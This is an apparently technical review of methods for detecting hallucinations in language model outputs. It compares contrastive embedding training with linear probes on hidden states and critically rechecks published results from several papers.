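Instead of comparing outputs with each other, a loss can compare each output with one fixed vector per class. Let c₁ be the prototype for hallucinated outputs, c₀ the prototype for faithful ones, and c_y the prototype of the output's own class, all of length 1. A simple version is

L = −log [ exp(z·c_y/τ) / (exp(z·c₁/τ) + exp(z·c₀/τ)) ]

The Truthfulness Separator Vector of Park and colleagues is an example of training towards two prototypes.

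If the prototypes are opposite (c₀ = −c₁), the formula gives the probability of hallucination as sigmoid(2z·c₁/τ). This is a linear probe with w = 2c₁/τ and b = 0, except that training moves the vectors z while w stays fixed.

In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) use opposite prototypes in a more elaborate loss for data in which one class is rare. They first place the common class's prototype at the point closest on average to the training embeddings, and the rare class's prototype at the opposite pole. The loss pulls an example toward its prototype only while the two are at least 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5 or less). Once they are closer than that, a loss similar to InfoNCE that uses no labels applies instead and keeps the embeddings spread out.

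### Where successful training ends

*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf et al., 2021) proves which arrangement of embeddings gives the lowest possible SupCon loss, assuming that all classes are equally common and that the encoder can put each training example anywhere on the sphere. In that arrangement, each class shrinks to a single point, and the points are spread out evenly, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between any two of K classes. With two classes, the cosine is −1, so faithful and hallucinated outputs are at opposite poles.

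A contrastive loss pushes the two classes apart, but they may stop before they are opposite. Suppose each class has already shrunk to a point and the cosine between the two points is c. An anchor with one positive and two negatives then has a loss of log(1 + 2exp((c − 1)/τ)). At a temperature τ of 0.1, this is 1.10 when the points coincide, 0.00009 when they are at right angles and 0.000000004 when they are opposite. The loss is lowest when the points are opposite, but almost nothing drives the classes further apart once they have passed a right angle. A real encoder may not be able to go further anyway. The image networks that Graf and colleagues trained replace negative numbers in their output with zero, so no two embeddings can be more than 90 degrees apart.

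Graf and colleagues proved that ordinary cross-entropy training has the same optimum when an encoder and a linear classifier train together with a limit on the length of the embeddings. Each class again shrinks to a point, and the points take up the same even arrangement. At least for balanced classes and a flexible encoder, any advantage of SupCon must therefore come from how training approaches the optimum and how close it gets, rather than from a better ideal geometry.

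Cross-entropy and SupCon differed in how quickly a network could fit wrong labels. Graf and colleagues randomly changed some labels in image data and counted the training steps until the network fitted every example. With cross-entropy, the count rose roughly in line with the share of wrong labels. With SupCon, it rose much faster, and at very high shares the network could no longer fit the data. They suggest this is because each wrong label in a SupCon batch conflicts with many pairs at once. Resistance to memorising wrong labels would be useful for hallucination detection, where labels are often noisy. With the original labels, though, the losses gave similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, test errors for SupCon and two versions of cross-entropy were all between 5.7% and 6.3% when the training data included altered copies of the images.

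The result for SupCon assumes balanced classes, and when one class is rare, both can end up in the same place.

### What the embedding loses

An embedding that maps all hallucinated outputs to one point keeps no information about how they differ. Discarding that information is partly the purpose of the training, because a detector shouldn't depend on whether a text is about bridges or ultrasound scans. According to *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023), gathering each class together should bring out its distinctive features and so help with new data.

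The same process removes the difference between a wrong date and an invented engineer. A detector that outputs a single score may not need that distinction for errors like those in its training data. But a user can't learn from such an embedding what kind of error to look for, and the embedding may place an unfamiliar kind of hallucination anywhere.

Lee and colleagues found signs that different kinds of hallucination also look different in the hidden states. They compared mean shifts across TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, another set of dialogues. The cosine between two datasets averaged only about 0.12, while two halves of TruthfulQA with different question categories had a cosine of 0.85. They conclude that the datasets contain different types of hallucination, but the halves of TruthfulQA also share their format and style, so differences in format between the datasets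 could produce the same pattern.

Several training choices limit the loss of detail. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) derives formulas for how much variation remains within each class and uses them to recommend settings that keep it above zero. The triplet loss allows more variation because any arrangement that respects the margin has zero loss. Schroff and colleagues preferred it to a loss on pairs because it lets pictures of one person stay spread out. Yamada and Arase's version of the triplet loss has no term that pulls together hallucinated outputs for different sources.

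Khosla and colleagues also put a small projection network between the encoder and the loss. After training, they discard it and use the encoder's output of 2,048 numbers instead of the 128 numbers that entered the loss. The encoder's output probably keeps some variation that the projection removes. Graf and colleagues' proof applies to the vectors that enter the loss, so it doesn't imply that the encoder's output has collapsed.

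### From an embedding to a verdict

A contrastive loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, so rotating all of them together leaves it unchanged. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine which region corresponds to hallucinated outputs or where the threshold lies. A separate step has to classify each output from its embedding.

The most common way to classify outputs from their embeddings is with a linear classifier. Khosla and colleagues froze the trained encoder and then fitted the classifier with cross-entropy, which took as few as 10 passes through the data. A simpler method is to average the embeddings of each class and assign a new output to the class with the closer average. If both averages are scaled to length 1, this is also a linear rule. It flags an output as hallucinated when z·(c₁ − c₀) is positive, where z is the output's embedding and c₁ and c₀ are the scaled averages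 for hallucinated and correct outputs. The direction c₁ − c₀ is the mean shift in the learned space. It ignores the scatter within each class, but ideal contrastive training leaves no scatter, and the mean shift then agrees with a fitted linear classifier.

A detector can also label an output by a vote among its k closest training examples. This works even if a class forms several clusters, but new outputs must land near training examples of the right class. When Nonkes and colleagues used the five nearest neighbours to assign one of four labels, average recall on validation data was 0.24, about the same as guessing. A small network trained on the same embeddings reached 0.36, and a graph network that learns how much to weight each neighbour reached 0.53. The embeddings evidently contained useful information, but new statements did not fall into clean clusters.

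When the source is the anchor, the obvious rule is to flag an output if it lies too far from its source. Schroff and colleagues decide in this way whether two photographs show the same person. Yamada and Arase don't use the distance at all after training. They train a classification head together with the encoder and rely on the head alone for the verdict. Their full loss is

L = triplet(e_a, e_p, e_n) + CE(e_a ⊕ e_g)

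where e_a, e_p and e_n are the embeddings of the source, the faithful output and the hallucinated output, and e_g is one of the two outputs. The symbol ⊕ means joining two vectors end to end, and CE is the cross-entropy of the head's prediction. A purely linear head would add a score for the source to a score for the output, which can't measure the distance between them. The comparison must therefore take place in the encoder or in a non-linear head.

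Mixing the two losses in this way is common because cross-entropy trains the head to predict the label, while the contrastive term compares texts directly, including a right and a wrong output for the same source. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* notes that a contrastive loss alone can't train the head to predict the label. The two-stage method of Khosla and colleagues applies the losses separately, so training the head doesn't change the encoder.

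### The exact difference from a linear probe

Both methods usually finish with a linear rule:

linear probe: p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

learned embedding: p = sigmoid(w·g(h) + b)

Linear probes and learned embeddings both keep the hidden state h fixed. A learned embedding adds a trained map g and applies the linear rule to g(h) instead of h.

If g is linear, it adds nothing that a probe couldn't represent. Multiplying h by a matrix A and then by w gives w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h, which is a probe on h with a different direction. To produce a boundary that a linear probe can't, g must be non-linear.

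Suppose each hidden state were a single number, with faithful outputs at 0, wrong dates at −1 and invented names at +1, and the two kinds of error were equally common. A linear rule could only rank the outputs in increasing or decreasing order of that number, so its AUROC would be 0.5. Squaring the number moves all the hallucinated outputs to 1 and leaves the faithful ones at 0, so any threshold between 0 and 1 separates them perfectly. Squaring also makes wrong dates and invented names indistinguishable.

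If a single direction already separates the classes well, as Aiersilan found for answers supplied by a benchmark, a learned embedding has little to add. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network with 256 hidden units on the same hidden states as their linear probe. Its AUROC differed from the probe's by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The network used an ordinary classification loss, but it could have learned a curved boundary if one had helped. However, these were paired examples, and a single direction may not separate hidden states from a model's own answers as well.

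A trained map can also help when a good direction exists but there are too few labels to find it among thousands of dimensions. With 200 labelled examples or fewer, Lee and colleagues got better results by first using the labels to reduce each hidden state to three numbers. Their map is linear, so it only makes a good direction easier to find. With 500 or more examples, a probe on the full hidden state was better.

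A map from hidden states to an embedding can't recover information that the hidden states lack. An encoder that starts from the text, like Yamada and Arase's, doesn't have this limit, because its training can change how it compares the summary with the passage.

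## How well do detectors with trained embeddings work?

Yamada and Arase trained RoBERTa on RAGTruth with and without contrastive training, which is the most direct way to find out what contrastive training adds to a text encoder. The contrastive version scored higher overall, but a change in threshold could account for the whole gain.

### One encoder with and without the triplet loss

The triples require both a faithful and a hallucinated response to the same input, so the test covers only 368 inputs. These have 2,208 responses, of which 901 were hallucinated. This selection makes the test a little artificial, because in real use nobody can set aside the inputs that every model gets right.

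The plain version trains with cross-entropy alone.

| Task | Hallucinated responses | Without triplet loss (precision, recall, F1) | With triplet loss (precision, recall, F1) | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 160 of 564 | 45.8%, 60.0%, 0.570 | 62.7%, 88.7%, 0.604 | 0.442 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 543 of 864 | 80.9%, 90.2%, 0.853 | 79.9%, 91.9%, 0.855 | 0.772 |
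| News summaries | 198 of 780 | 34.2%, 27.3%, 0.303 | 33.5%, 54.0%, 0.414 | 0.405 |
| All | 901 of 2,208 | 78.3%, 58.2%, 0.668 | 59.8%, 83.1%, 0.695 | 0.580 |

The last column follows from the numbers of hallucinated responses. The other scores are those that Yamada and Arase published.

The triplet loss raised RoBERTa's overall F1 from 0.668 to 0.695. Asking GPT-4o whether each response contained a hallucination gave a slightly lower F1 of 0.688, and RoBERTa was about 67 times faster. With Phi-3.5-mini in place of RoBERTa, the triplet loss raised F1 only from 0.685 to 0.686.

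In both cases recall rose and precision fell, as also happens when a detector's threshold is lowered. The overall figures imply that the plain RoBERTa classifier flagged about 670 responses, 145 of them wrongly, and that the contrastive version flagged about 1,250, roughly 500 of them wrongly. Yamada and Arase don't report an AUROC or results at other thresholds, so their figures don't show whether the contrastive version is a better detector or only flags more responses.

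A rough estimate of the effect of changing the threshold assumes that the scores of each class follow a normal distribution and that both distributions have the same spread. Under these assumptions, the plain classifier's overall figures imply that the two averages are 1.43 standard deviations apart. Lowering its threshold until recall reached 83.1% would give a precision of about 64% and an F1 of about 0.72, which is better than the contrastive version's 0.695. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so this doesn't prove that the plain classifier is better.

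Some of the published figures also contradict each other. For question answering, the contrastive version's listed precision of 62.7% and recall of 88.7% give an F1 of 0.735, not the published 0.604. The plain classifier's listed precision of 45.8% would give 0.604 with that recall. That precision also fits the contrastive version's overall precision much better, so the two figures were probably swapped. Swapping them back still leaves the plain classifier's F1 for question answering inconsistent with its precision and recall.

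The plain classifier's overall recall of 58.2% is a more serious problem, because it contradicts the task scores. The classifier's recall on business descriptions and summaries amounts to about 544 correctly flagged responses, which is already 60% of the 901 it should have flagged, without counting any from question answering. Combining all three tasks gives a recall of about 71% and an F1 between 0.68 and 0.70, depending on how one corrects the question-answering figures. The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.69 for the contrastive version and for both versions of Phi-3.5-mini. Perhaps the task scores and the overall scores come from different training runs. If the task scores are right, the triplet loss made almost no difference overall.

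F1 rose most on the summary task, from 0.303 to 0.414, but flagging every summary as hallucinated would score 0.405. Yamada and Arase suggest that a model as small as RoBERTa may struggle to compare a long article with a short summary in detail.

Input length may be part of the problem. Kovács and Recski (2025) found in *LettuceDetect* that RAGTruth examples average 801 tokens, while RoBERTa can take in only 512 at a time. Their detector, which Rathmayr and colleagues compared with probes, is a text classifier that uses ModernBERT, a newer encoder for long texts, and no contrastive loss. Its smaller version reached an F1 of 0.761 on the whole RAGTruth test set and 0.505 on summaries. The larger version reached 0.792 and 0.597. The gap between the two studies is approximate because their test sets differ, but it is several times larger than the gain from the triplet loss.

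### Responses with only a few hallucinated words

Yamada and Arase consider their method especially good at finding sparse hallucinations. They grouped the hallucinated responses by the share of tokens that annotators had marked as hallucinated, and separately by the number of marked passages. Responses with a small share of marked tokens were the most common and the hardest to detect. The contrastive detector caught many more of these than GPT-4o did.

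This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the triplet loss, because it leaves out the plain classifier. It also counts only hallucinated responses, so false alarms don't affect the result. According to the overall figures, the contrastive detector wrongly flagged about 39% of faithful responses and GPT-4o about 6%. A detector that flags so many responses will catch more of the sparse errors even if it is no better at recognising them.

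Results also varied widely with the model that wrote the response. The contrastive detector's F1 was 0.770 on responses by Llama 2 7B and 0.163 on those by GPT-4. Only 35 of GPT-4's 368 responses were hallucinated, and flagging all 368 would have given a slightly higher F1 of 0.174.

### Other contrastively trained text encoders

In the graph network of Nonkes and colleagues, each node is a true or misleading biomedical answer written by Llama 2 13B. The network links two answers if the cosine similarity of their BERT embeddings is above 0.85.

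On test data, SupCon training raised the network's average recall over four classes from 0.483 to 0.514, while precision fell from 0.560 to 0.543. The test was lenient because Nonkes and colleagues split the data by sentence, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and the test data. Checking a new answer requires comparing it with all existing ones, which makes the method hard to use at scale.

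For a more recent detector, CPIL, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) made positive pairs by translating each document and claim into French, Spanish or Chinese and back into English (*Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*). The back-translated text should have the same meaning in different words, so the encoder learns to place it near the original. The negatives are pairs of claims about the same document, one supported and one not. In the bridge example, a reworded version of "the bridge opened in 1932" would be a positive for the original, and "the bridge opened in 1923" would be a negative. After this stage, Lin and colleagues trained the encoder and a small classifier with cross-entropy.

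CPIL's average F1 on a collection of 11 datasets was 0.791, compared with 0.768 for the same encoder without the contrastive stage. Most of the difference comes from one dataset of news summaries, where F1 rose from 0.709 to 0.920. Over the other ten, the average was 0.779 with the contrastive stage and 0.774 without it. On the RAGTruth part of the collection, adding the paraphrases to the ordinary training data gave a higher F1 (0.861) than CPIL (0.847). These scores are for single claims, so they aren't comparable with the scores above, which are for whole responses.

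The choice of translation language mattered more than the contrastive stage. With Spanish alone, CPIL's average fell to 0.720, well below the plain classifier. Lin and colleagues suspect that Spanish translations are too close to the English wording for the encoder to learn much from them.

The stronger claim for CPIL is that it needs fewer labels. It used about 1% of some 16,700 labelled examples, or roughly 170, while the plain classifier apparently used nearly all of them. Matching or beating the plain classifier with so few labels would be useful in practice. But Lin and colleagues give no result for a plain classifier trained on the same 1%, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from contrastive training and how much from an encoder that already needs few examples.

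### A single vector added to the language model

The Truthfulness Separator Vector of Park and colleagues also aims to need fewer labels, but it works inside a language model. The vector v has the same dimension as a hidden state (4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B). The model first answers a question as usual. Then the detector runs the question and the finished answer through the model again, adding 5v to every token's hidden state at one layer (layer 9 for TruthfulQA).

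The addition doesn't make truthful and hallucinated answers easier to separate at that layer, because it moves both by the same amount. A linear probe there would only need a different b. The separation comes from the later layers, which are non-linear, so the same shift can affect different hidden states differently. Training adjusts the shift so that the two classes end up in different directions at the final layer.

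To score an answer, the detector applies the prototype formula given earlier to the last token's hidden state there, with a temperature of 0.1.

Training has two stages. In the first, Park and colleagues adjust v over 20 passes through 32 labelled answers, and after each pass they move each prototype slightly towards the average of its class. The second stage adds unlabelled answers, which a deployed model produces in large numbers anyway. After only 32 examples, the partly trained detector might strongly favour one class, so labelling each new answer by its more probable class could give too many answers the same label.

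Park and colleagues therefore assign the labels by optimal transport, a method for distributing weight with the lowest total penalty. For each unlabelled answer, the method divides one unit of weight between the classes. The penalty for giving weight to a class is higher when the detector's probability for that class is low. Each class's share of the total weight must match its share of the 32 labelled answers.

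Suppose four answers have hallucination probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and half of the labelled answers are hallucinated. Assigning each answer to its more probable class would label all four as hallucinated. Optimal transport must give half of the weight to the truthful class, so it labels the two answers with the lowest hallucination probabilities, 0.7 and 0.6, as truthful.

Park and colleagues keep the 128 answers with the most certain labels and train again on these and the original 32. On TruthfulQA, 95.3% of the added labels were correct.

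The table shows the detectors' AUROCs on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions from four datasets. The classifier in the first column is the neural network of Azaria and Mitchell, which Park and colleagues trained on unmodified hidden states using all the labels. Training the vector used 32 labelled examples for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of the other datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier, all labels | Vector, 32 or 64 labels | Vector, all labels |
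|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.782 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| TriviaQA | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.872 |
| SciQ | 0.773 | 0.858 | 0.886 |
| NQ Open | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.780 |

With 32 labels, the vector performs nearly as well as it does with all of them. It also beats the classifier on every dataset, except that with Qwen2.5 7B it lost on TriviaQA, by 0.798 to 0.820. The method does save labels, but fewer than this implies, because Park and colleagues also used 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer and other settings. They did not compare the vector with a well-tuned linear probe, but Lee and colleagues later did.

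Park and colleagues conclude that reshaping the hidden states is critical, because the prototypes without the vector reached an AUROC of only 0.522 on TruthfulQA. But the neural classifier reached 0.782 using the same model's unmodified hidden states, so those states contained usable information.

The prototypes may explain the low score. In the published settings, they start as random vectors, and each update keeps 99% of the old prototype. After the 20 updates of the first stage, about 82% of the weight is still on the random starting point (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). Comparing hidden states with two mostly random directions would give an AUROC near 0.5 even if a fitted probe could separate the classes well.

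The training procedure seems to matter more than the use of a single vector. Park and colleagues applied the same procedure to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model. LoRA scored 0.836 on TruthfulQA, almost the same as the vector's 0.842, but it needed about 3.4 million trainable parameters.

The scores depend on how answers are graded. In the main results, an answer counts as truthful if BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity, rates it close enough to a reference answer. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the vector's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751, still above the classifier's, which fell to 0.707.

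Using larger language models didn't reliably improve detection. Park and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 14B on TruthfulQA and SciQ, and in three of the four cases the vector had a lower AUROC than with the smaller model of the same family. For Llama on SciQ, it fell from 0.858 to 0.750. All these tests use short answers. For long texts, Park and colleagues propose splitting the text into short question-answer pairs and checking each one, but they haven't tested this.

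### A contrastive probe and a contrastive score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) combine contrastive training with probing in *Two Birds with One Stone*. Their method, SPACE, uses a contrastive loss to train probes on a model's unmodified internal vectors. These vectors are the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that carry information between tokens. For each head, they record one vector for a question with a correct answer and another for the same question with a hallucinated answer.

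An ordinary probe predicts a label for each vector separately. The SPACE probe turns two vectors x₁ and x₂ into features f(x₁) and f(x₂), and computes sigmoid(f(x₁)·f(x₂)) as the probability that the pair is a true match. Training with cross-entropy raises the dot product for matching pairs and lowers it for other pairs.

Each head has several probe directions, and Wang and colleagues add a second loss term meant to keep them perpendicular, so that each picks up something different. But the published term sums sigmoid(θᵢ·θⱼ) over pairs of directions, and this sigmoid keeps falling as the angle between two directions increases past 90°, so it is lower for opposite directions than for perpendicular ones.

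Wang and colleagues use the probes to choose which heads to edit. They pick heads whose probes do well on both TruthfulQA and PDTB, a collection of texts annotated for how their parts relate to each other, and shift the outputs of these heads while the model writes. With Llama 2 7B Chat, a combined score for true and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 57.6% to 67.1%. This score measures the edited model's answers, so it doesn't show how well the probes detect hallucinations in finished text, or whether using probes trained with an ordinary loss would have led to a worse choice of heads.

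PALE, another recent method, has a "Contrastive Mahalanobis Score", but it uses no contrastive loss and trains no embedding. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, had Claude write truthful and hallucinated answers to each training question. They ran these through an open model and described the hidden states of each class by an average μ and a covariance matrix C. The distance from a new hidden state z to a class is

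MD(z; μ, C) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)]

This is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the scatter of the class. If two numbers vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, a difference of 1 is 0.5 standard deviations in the first and 2 in the second. The score is the distance to the hallucinated class minus the distance to the truthful class. A high score should therefore mean that an answer is truthful, although Li and colleagues describe the opposite.

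The method is closely related to Fisher's discriminant. If both classes had the same covariance matrix and the score used squared distances, the score would rank outputs exactly as Fisher's direction does. Using a separate matrix for each class allows a curved boundary. PALE keeps only the five directions in which each class varies most. These need not be the directions in which the two classes differ, so PALE may discard part of the signal.

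PALE is trained on answers written to order but tested on the model's own answers. In the pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction derived from supplied answers was useless on answers the model wrote itself. With a Llama 3.1 model, PALE reached an AUROC of 0.732 on TruthfulQA and 0.802 on TriviaQA. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about given passages, it reached only 0.579, while measuring how similar several sampled answers were gave 0.744. With the other two models, PALE reached 0.786 and 0.790 on CoQA.

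Li and colleagues report that PALE outperforms all the methods they compared it with. But in their table, asking Llama to judge its own answers on TruthfulQA scored 0.818, which PALE did not beat.

### Why plots of separated clusters are weak evidence

Papers on trained embeddings often include a two-dimensional plot in which truthful and hallucinated outputs form separate groups. Park and colleagues show such a plot for their vector. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) uses partly separated groups to support its claim that hidden states reflect hallucination.

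Many of these plots use t-SNE, a method that reduces thousands of dimensions to two and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. For each point, it turns the squared distance d² to every other point into a weight exp(−d²/2σ²) and divides each weight by their sum. It then arranges the points in the plot to reproduce these shares. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) points out that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the plot unchanged, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

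Suppose that points in the same group are 1 apart and points in different groups are 3 apart. Adding 100 to the squared distances raises them from 1 and 9 to 101 and 109, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.44. These differ by only 4%, yet t-SNE can produce the same plot from both datasets. Bergam and colleagues proved that even a perfectly clustered plot can come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weakly separated.

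The overlap in Park and colleagues' plot of unmodified hidden states is not conclusive either, because the neural classifier separated such states fairly well. In thousands of dimensions, a useful difference can be too small to affect the distances between points.

For example, hidden states might consist of 4,096 independent numbers, each with a variance of 1, with class averages that differ by 2 in only one of them. The average squared distance would be 8,192 between two outputs of the same class and 8,196 between outputs of different classes, so a plot based on distances would show one mixed cloud. A linear probe that used the number whose average differs would reach an AUROC of 0.92.

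A plot of the training data should show separate groups even if the detector fails on new text, because contrastive training directly rewards that separation. In Nonkes and colleagues' experiments, SupCon training raised the graph network's recall from 0.51 to 0.82 on the training data, but only from 0.50 to 0.53 on validation data. Yamada and Arase don't state whether the separate peaks in their distance plots come from training or test responses.

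## Which works better on the same hidden states?

In the most direct test so far, a linear probe on the last token's hidden state beat two methods that train an embedding. Lee and colleagues ran all three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used paired examples, with 4,135 answers from TruthfulQA, 20,000 dialogue responses from HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial.

One of the two competing methods was the Truthfulness Separator Vector, which Park and colleagues add to the hidden states inside the model. The other was Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP), which Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*. CLAP takes the last token's hidden state at every layer and shrinks each one to 128 numbers. It then passes this sequence through a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each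 layer. The transformer produces one vector for the whole output, and a linear classifier uses that vector to label the output.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes at five layers, averaged | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Small neural network, best layer | 0.941 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.952 |
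| Linear probe, middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.916 |
| Truthfulness Separator Vector | 0.812 | 0.677 | 0.642 | 0.710 |

The "best layer" is the one that did best in testing, so the results in the second and third rows benefit slightly from hindsight. The detector in the first row doesn't have this advantage, because Lee and colleagues scored every layer on the training data alone, fitted a probe at each of the five best layers, and averaged the five probabilities. This detector beat CLAP in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Even the probe at the middle layer, which needs no search, did better than CLAP on average.

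### How even the comparison was

The separator vector was at a large disadvantage. Park and colleagues designed it to work with a few dozen labels, on answers that a model writes itself, and in that setting it reached 0.842 on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B. The linear probe trained on four fifths of each dataset, or between 3,300 and 16,000 labelled outputs. Lee and colleagues describe the vector as semi-supervised but don't state how many labels they gave it. If they used 32 for TruthfulQA, as Park and colleagues did, and 64 for each of the other two datasets, the probe had about 100 times as many labels on TruthfulQA, 250 times on HaluEval and 70 times on FaithDial.

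It is also unclear what Lee and colleagues tested. They write that every method ran on the same saved hidden states, but the vector has an effect only when the changed hidden states pass through the model's later layers. They also write that they used the official implementation, which presumably runs the model again. They acknowledge that they tested methods built for generated text outside those methods' normal setting, and they don't dispute the published results.

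Lee and colleagues tested CLAP with three-fold cross-validation and the other methods with five-fold, so CLAP trained on two thirds of the data instead of four fifths. This is a modest disadvantage, but CLAP and the best-layer probe differ by only 0.024, and other choices in the same study had effects of that size. For example, on the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, using a much stronger penalty than the default raised the best-layer probe from 0.935 to 0.957. Lee and colleagues describe no comparable tuning for CLAP, whereas Suresh and colleagues chose its learning rate and number of transformer layers on held-out data.

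Two small neural networks in the study differ by even more. The network in the table scored 0.952, while Azaria and Mitchell's network scored 0.919 at the same layers. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to the linear boundary between the classes, but a neural network can learn a linear boundary, and their own evidently did. The difference must come from the details of training, which could also explain CLAP's shortfall.

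Another weakness affects all the detectors that had many labels. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the 4,135 answers average about five per question, and some are rewordings of each other. Lee and colleagues don't mention keeping all answers to a question in the same fold. If they didn't, a detector could have been trained on one wording of an answer and tested on another.

The two papers describe CLAP's loss differently. Lee and colleagues write that the official code trains CLAP with a supervised contrastive loss and a classifier. Suresh and colleagues describe training with binary cross-entropy and mention no contrastive loss in the main text or appendices. The documentation of the code, *Cross Layer Attention Probing* by the GitHub user itsmemala, lists the training scripts but not the loss. CLAP trains an embedding in either case, but if Suresh and colleagues' original description is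 right, CLAP's result is evidence about learned embeddings in general and not about contrastive training.

Lee and colleagues also built twelve designs of their own, and the best scored 0.890 on the same data. Most of the designs reduce the hidden states to a small set of features, such as how the length of the vector changes from layer to layer. None uses a supervised contrastive loss, so their low scores aren't evidence for or against it.

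### What the mean shift accounts for

Lee and colleagues argue that simple probes suffice because the hallucination signal is mostly a mean shift, the difference between the average hidden states of the two classes. To support this, they measured how well a classifier does with different parts of the hidden state.

| What the classifier uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean shift only | 0.834 |
| The mean shift and four further directions | 0.891 |
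| Everything, shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 |
| Everything, logistic regression without a penalty | 0.928 |
| Everything, logistic regression with a strong penalty | 0.952 |
| Everything except the mean shift | 0.499 |

Shrinkage discriminant analysis is a version of Fisher's discriminant for cases with too little data to estimate the covariance matrix Σ reliably. It replaces Σ with

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + αsI

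where s is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0, this is Fisher's discriminant. With α = 1, the matrix treats all directions alike, and the classifier uses the mean shift. Values in between keep the matrix invertible and reduce the weight of directions whose variance is very small, perhaps only by chance.

The shrinkage method gained 0.920 − 0.834 = 0.086 over the mean shift, while the strongest probe gained 0.952 − 0.834 = 0.118. The first gain is 73% of the second. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the gap reflects the difficulty of estimating covariances and not a curved boundary. In fact none of the gap requires a curved boundary, because logistic regression is also linear. (How much the penalty contributes is less certain. A later table in the paper gives logistic regression without a penalty 0.950 over the same nine conditions,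 not 0.928.)

Detection fell to chance when the mean shift was removed. This result follows from algebra and would be about the same for any data, so it doesn't prove that the mean shift is necessary, as Lee and colleagues claim it does.

Let d = μ₁ − μ₀ be the mean shift in the training data, and let u be the same vector scaled to length 1. Removing the mean shift replaces each hidden state h with

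h′ = h − (h·u)u

The difference between the class averages becomes d − (d·u)u. Since d points along u, this is d − d = 0, so both classes now have the same average.

Suppose that n₁ of the n training outputs are hallucinated and n₀ are faithful. If the weight vector w of a logistic regression is zero, every output gets the same probability, and the best choice for it is n₁/n. The slope of the loss at that point, as w starts to change, is

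−(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − n₁/n) h′ᵢ = −(n₁n₀/n²)(μ′₁ − μ′₀) = 0

where yᵢ is 1 for a hallucinated output and 0 for a faithful one, and μ′₁ and μ′₀ are the new class averages. The penalty also has zero slope at w = 0. The loss is convex, meaning that it has no local dips, so a point with zero slope is a minimum. The best weight vector is therefore zero, every output gets the same score, and the AUROC is 0.5. The nine measured values lie between 0.490 and 0.506.

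Under a linear rule, a class's average score equals the score of its average hidden state. If hallucinated and faithful outputs have the same average hidden state, no choice of weights can give the hallucinated outputs a higher average score.

The collapse to 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the signal has one dimension. In the earlier example with two numbers, the class averages differed by 1 in each, and the variances were 4 and 0.25. The mean shift, (1, 1), gave an AUROC of 0.75, and Fisher's direction, (0.25, 4), gave 0.93. Removing the mean shift leaves only the difference between the two numbers, which has the same average in both classes and gives an AUROC of 0.5. Yet this difference is what raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.93. Fisher's score can be written as

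0.25h₁ + 4h₂ = 2.125(h₁ + h₂) − 1.875(h₁ − h₂)

The sum h₁ + h₂ contains the mean shift and the large scatter of h₁. The difference h₁ − h₂ contains the same scatter but no mean shift. It is useless alone, but subtracting it from the sum cancels most of the noise.

Other results in the study suggest that real hidden states also carry much of their signal in combinations like this. A probe that used 100 randomly chosen numbers out of about 4,000 reached an AUROC of 0.840, slightly higher than the mean shift calculated from all of them. Adding four directions to the mean shift raised the AUROC by 0.057, although none of the four alone could have helped a linear classifier.

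Removing the mean shift would be a more informative test with a non-linear detector. In the earlier example, with faithful outputs at 0 and errors at −1 and +1, the two classes have the same average, so logistic regression would find no difference between them, but a neural network could still separate them. Lee and colleagues don't report how their neural network performs on hidden states without the mean shift.

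They compare the scatter of the two classes instead. The 20 largest eigenvalues of each class's covariance matrix, which measure the variance along its main directions, have a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98 between the classes. They conclude from this that the classes differ in their averages and not in their scatter. But the correlation would be just as high if one class had twice the scatter of the other in every direction. Eigenvalues also don't show where the main directions point. For example, a class with variances of 4 and 0.25 along two coordinates has the same eigenvalues as one with variances of 0.25 and 4.

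The stronger evidence for simple probes is that the neural network, which could have used such differences, only tied with the linear probe.

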